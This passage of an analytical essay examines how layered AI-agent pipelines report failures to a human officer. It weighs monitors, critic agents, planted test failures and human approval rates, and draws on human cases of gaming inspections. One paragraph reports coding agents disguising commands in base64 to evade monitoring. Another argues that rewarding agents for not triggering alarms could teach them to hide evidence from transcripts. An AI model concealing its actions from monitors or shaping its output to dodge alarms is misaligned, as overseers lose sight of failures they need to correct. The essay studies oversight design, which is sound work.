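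Some evidence on people now suggests that his fresh reviewer is unrealistically accurate. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent, which asks permission before it acts (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). One request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command, and the testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. They refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. At the early rate, the officer's 30 checks would find two or three hidden failures.

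She would probably do better than the testers, who were working on somebody else's code in a test environment and had not been told to look for danger. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with its automated monitor, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Still, even a much more careful reader would fall well short of the perfect one in the arithmetic above. Reid and colleagues add that overworked reviewers may gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge the work, and that this can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

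### The other remedies in the same pipeline

The critic, the planted failure, the dissent field and the logs are hard to include in the calculation that produced 97 per cent, because most of them address problems other than delivery.

| Remedy | What it does for the readiness report | Fault it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | Delivers the failures that workers disclosed | The middle layers soften |
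| Monitor agent | Finds failures that are in a transcript but missing from the report | The worker omits |
| Critic agent | Argues that the reported facts support a worse conclusion | The evidence is misread |
| Planted failure | Measures how much each layer loses | Omission and softening, by showing where they occur |
| Dissent field | Carries a worker's objection to the merged record and requires a reply | The middle layers soften; to a small extent, the top does not listen |
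| Logs | Show which records the agents opened and what came back | The worker omits, or misreads a faulty result |

Suppose 45 of a battalion's 50 trucks are fit for use and the summary lists the battalion as 90 per cent ready. A critic might notice that the five broken trucks are its only fuel tankers, so the battalion can't go far. Neither the copy nor the monitor would have helped, because all the facts had already arrived. The critic is also the remedy most likely to bother the officer needlessly, since it will raise concerns about battalions that are fine.

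Planting a failure doesn't catch any real ones, but it provides the figures 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. If the tests showed that workers disclosed 95 per cent of failures, the copies alone would do nearly as well as the copies and the better monitor together do with these figures.

The dissent field catches some of the same errors as the copy. If the merged record lists a truck as fit and its worker disagrees, the software sends the objection past the middle agent. A worker that overlooked the brake test would have no reason to object. But being asked whether they disagree may prompt some workers to check again, and if disclosure rose from 0.7 to 0.8, reports of ten more failures in every hundred would arrive without a monitor.

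None of these remedies can establish whether a truck is fit if no mechanic has inspected it. The logs can show that its file is empty, and a critic can ask why, but someone still has to go to the truck and try the brakes. An unannounced inspection does that, and is the closest equivalent here to the red team at the airport checkpoint. Inspections are slow, so a headquarters could check only a few vehicles a day. If it chose them at random, it would still get an independent estimate of how many vehicles listed as "fit" are actually unfit.

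### When the chain learns what to expect

All the probabilities so far stay the same after headquarters introduces a remedy, but people change their behavior in response. At the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, where an explosion killed 29 miners in April 2010, staff alerted people underground whenever inspectors arrived on the property, according to MSHA, the federal mine safety agency. MSHA found that this gave foremen time to correct or conceal violations. The chief of security had directed staff to give the warnings, and a federal court convicted him of lying to the agency about the practice.

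The company, Massey Energy, also kept two sets of books. It recorded hazards in an internal production book and listed fewer in the official examination book that inspectors read. Safety+Health's *MSHA* reports that an agency official cited three dates on which the production book recorded safety problems that the official one left out. Managers also intimidated miners out of reporting hazards. The company therefore had a way to counter inspections, raw-data access and bypass channels at once. The production book also shows that management had accurate information and filtered only what the government saw.

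Guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee similarly compromised a red-team test. Shortly before a mock attack in June 2003, two of them were able to look at computer simulations of the four scenarios. The test was supposed to supply realistic data for the site's security plan, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). POGO's *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 Is Nothing New* quotes the inspector general as calling the results "tainted and unreliable". The inspectors also heard of improper conduct in such tests going back to the mid-1980s. After a real security breach at the site, the same office wrote a *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012).

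*How we monitor internal coding agents* lists cases in which OpenAI's agents tried to evade monitoring by disguising commands in base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The monitor caught these cases, and the post does not trace them to training. But if developers reward the readiness workers for not triggering alarms, a worker may learn to disclose more, to leave less in the transcript, or both.

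A mixture of the two can look like progress. Suppose disclosure rises from 0.7 to 0.8, while the monitor's catch rate on undisclosed failures falls from 90 to 50 per cent. True alarms drop from 45 a day to 17 and the reports become more honest, but the failures that neither the reports nor the monitor reveals rise from 5 a day to 17. The headquarters would see this rise only if it kept planting failures that the workers could not recognise as tests.

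Rauba and colleagues recall the standard answer from economics that an employer who cannot watch the effort should tie the reward to the outcome. For the readiness workers, that means scoring a report on whether the truck's brakes work when a mechanic later tries them. The rule is good where somebody does check later, but nobody will check most of a thousand vehicles, and for those the developers would be back to rewarding reports that look right.

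### A reader who does not act

Even a pipeline that reports 97 per cent of failures is of little use if the officer ignores the reports. If she acts on one reported failure in three, the headquarters deals with 32 per cent of its failures. It would deal with more if she received only the original summary and acted on everything in it.

Researchers who study software projects call this the deaf effect. The term comes from Mark Keil and Daniel Robey, who had interviewed auditors about warnings that managers ignored. In *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (Cuellar, 2007), 105 undergraduates played a project leader who receives a report of serious problems and must either launch the system or delay it for more tests. They were more willing to delay the launch when the report seemed relevant to them, which depended partly on whether its author was credible and had the job of reporting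 problems. *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (2014) also found that people ignored bad news from someone who wasn't credible or didn't have that job.

The relationship between messenger and recipient also matters. In two experiments in *Collaborative partner or opponent* (Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur, 2016), people took a warning more seriously, and were less willing to continue the project, when they saw the messenger as a partner. *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* tested whether support from the top has the same effect. Accounting students imagined running a prestigious pensions project that an internal auditor had told them to redirect. Strong backing from the board made no overall difference to whether they listened. It helped an auditor they saw as an opponent and seemed to harm one they saw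 as a partner, though the harm could easily be a fluke, since there were only 78 usable answers spread over four versions of the scenario.

These were role-plays, mostly with students, and the warnings came from people. If the findings carry over to a monitor agent, its false alarms do more harm than wasting reading time. An officer who has opened 30 alarms and found half of them baseless has good reason to think the monitor unreliable, and she may doubt the next true alarm. An alarm that quotes the failed brake test and names a spare truck would at least look more like help than an accusation.

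The form of the question may matter too. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent reject only 3 per cent of requests to run a single command, but 39 per cent of the plans it proposes. This may be because plans are wrong more often. Still, asking an officer each morning whether a battalion can move, with its unresolved failures listed beside the question, gives her a decision to make, which a stream of alarms does not.

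The headquarters can also change the default, so that the software counts a truck as unfit as soon as the monitor raises an alarm, until she or a mechanic overrules it. About 833 of the 1,000 vehicles have no failure, so the invented monitor would wrongly take about 42 of them off the list every morning, and commanders would soon demand an end to the rule. With the error rates of Anthropic's two-stage monitor, about three would be wrongly removed. Even under this rule, she could still overrule every alarm without reading it.
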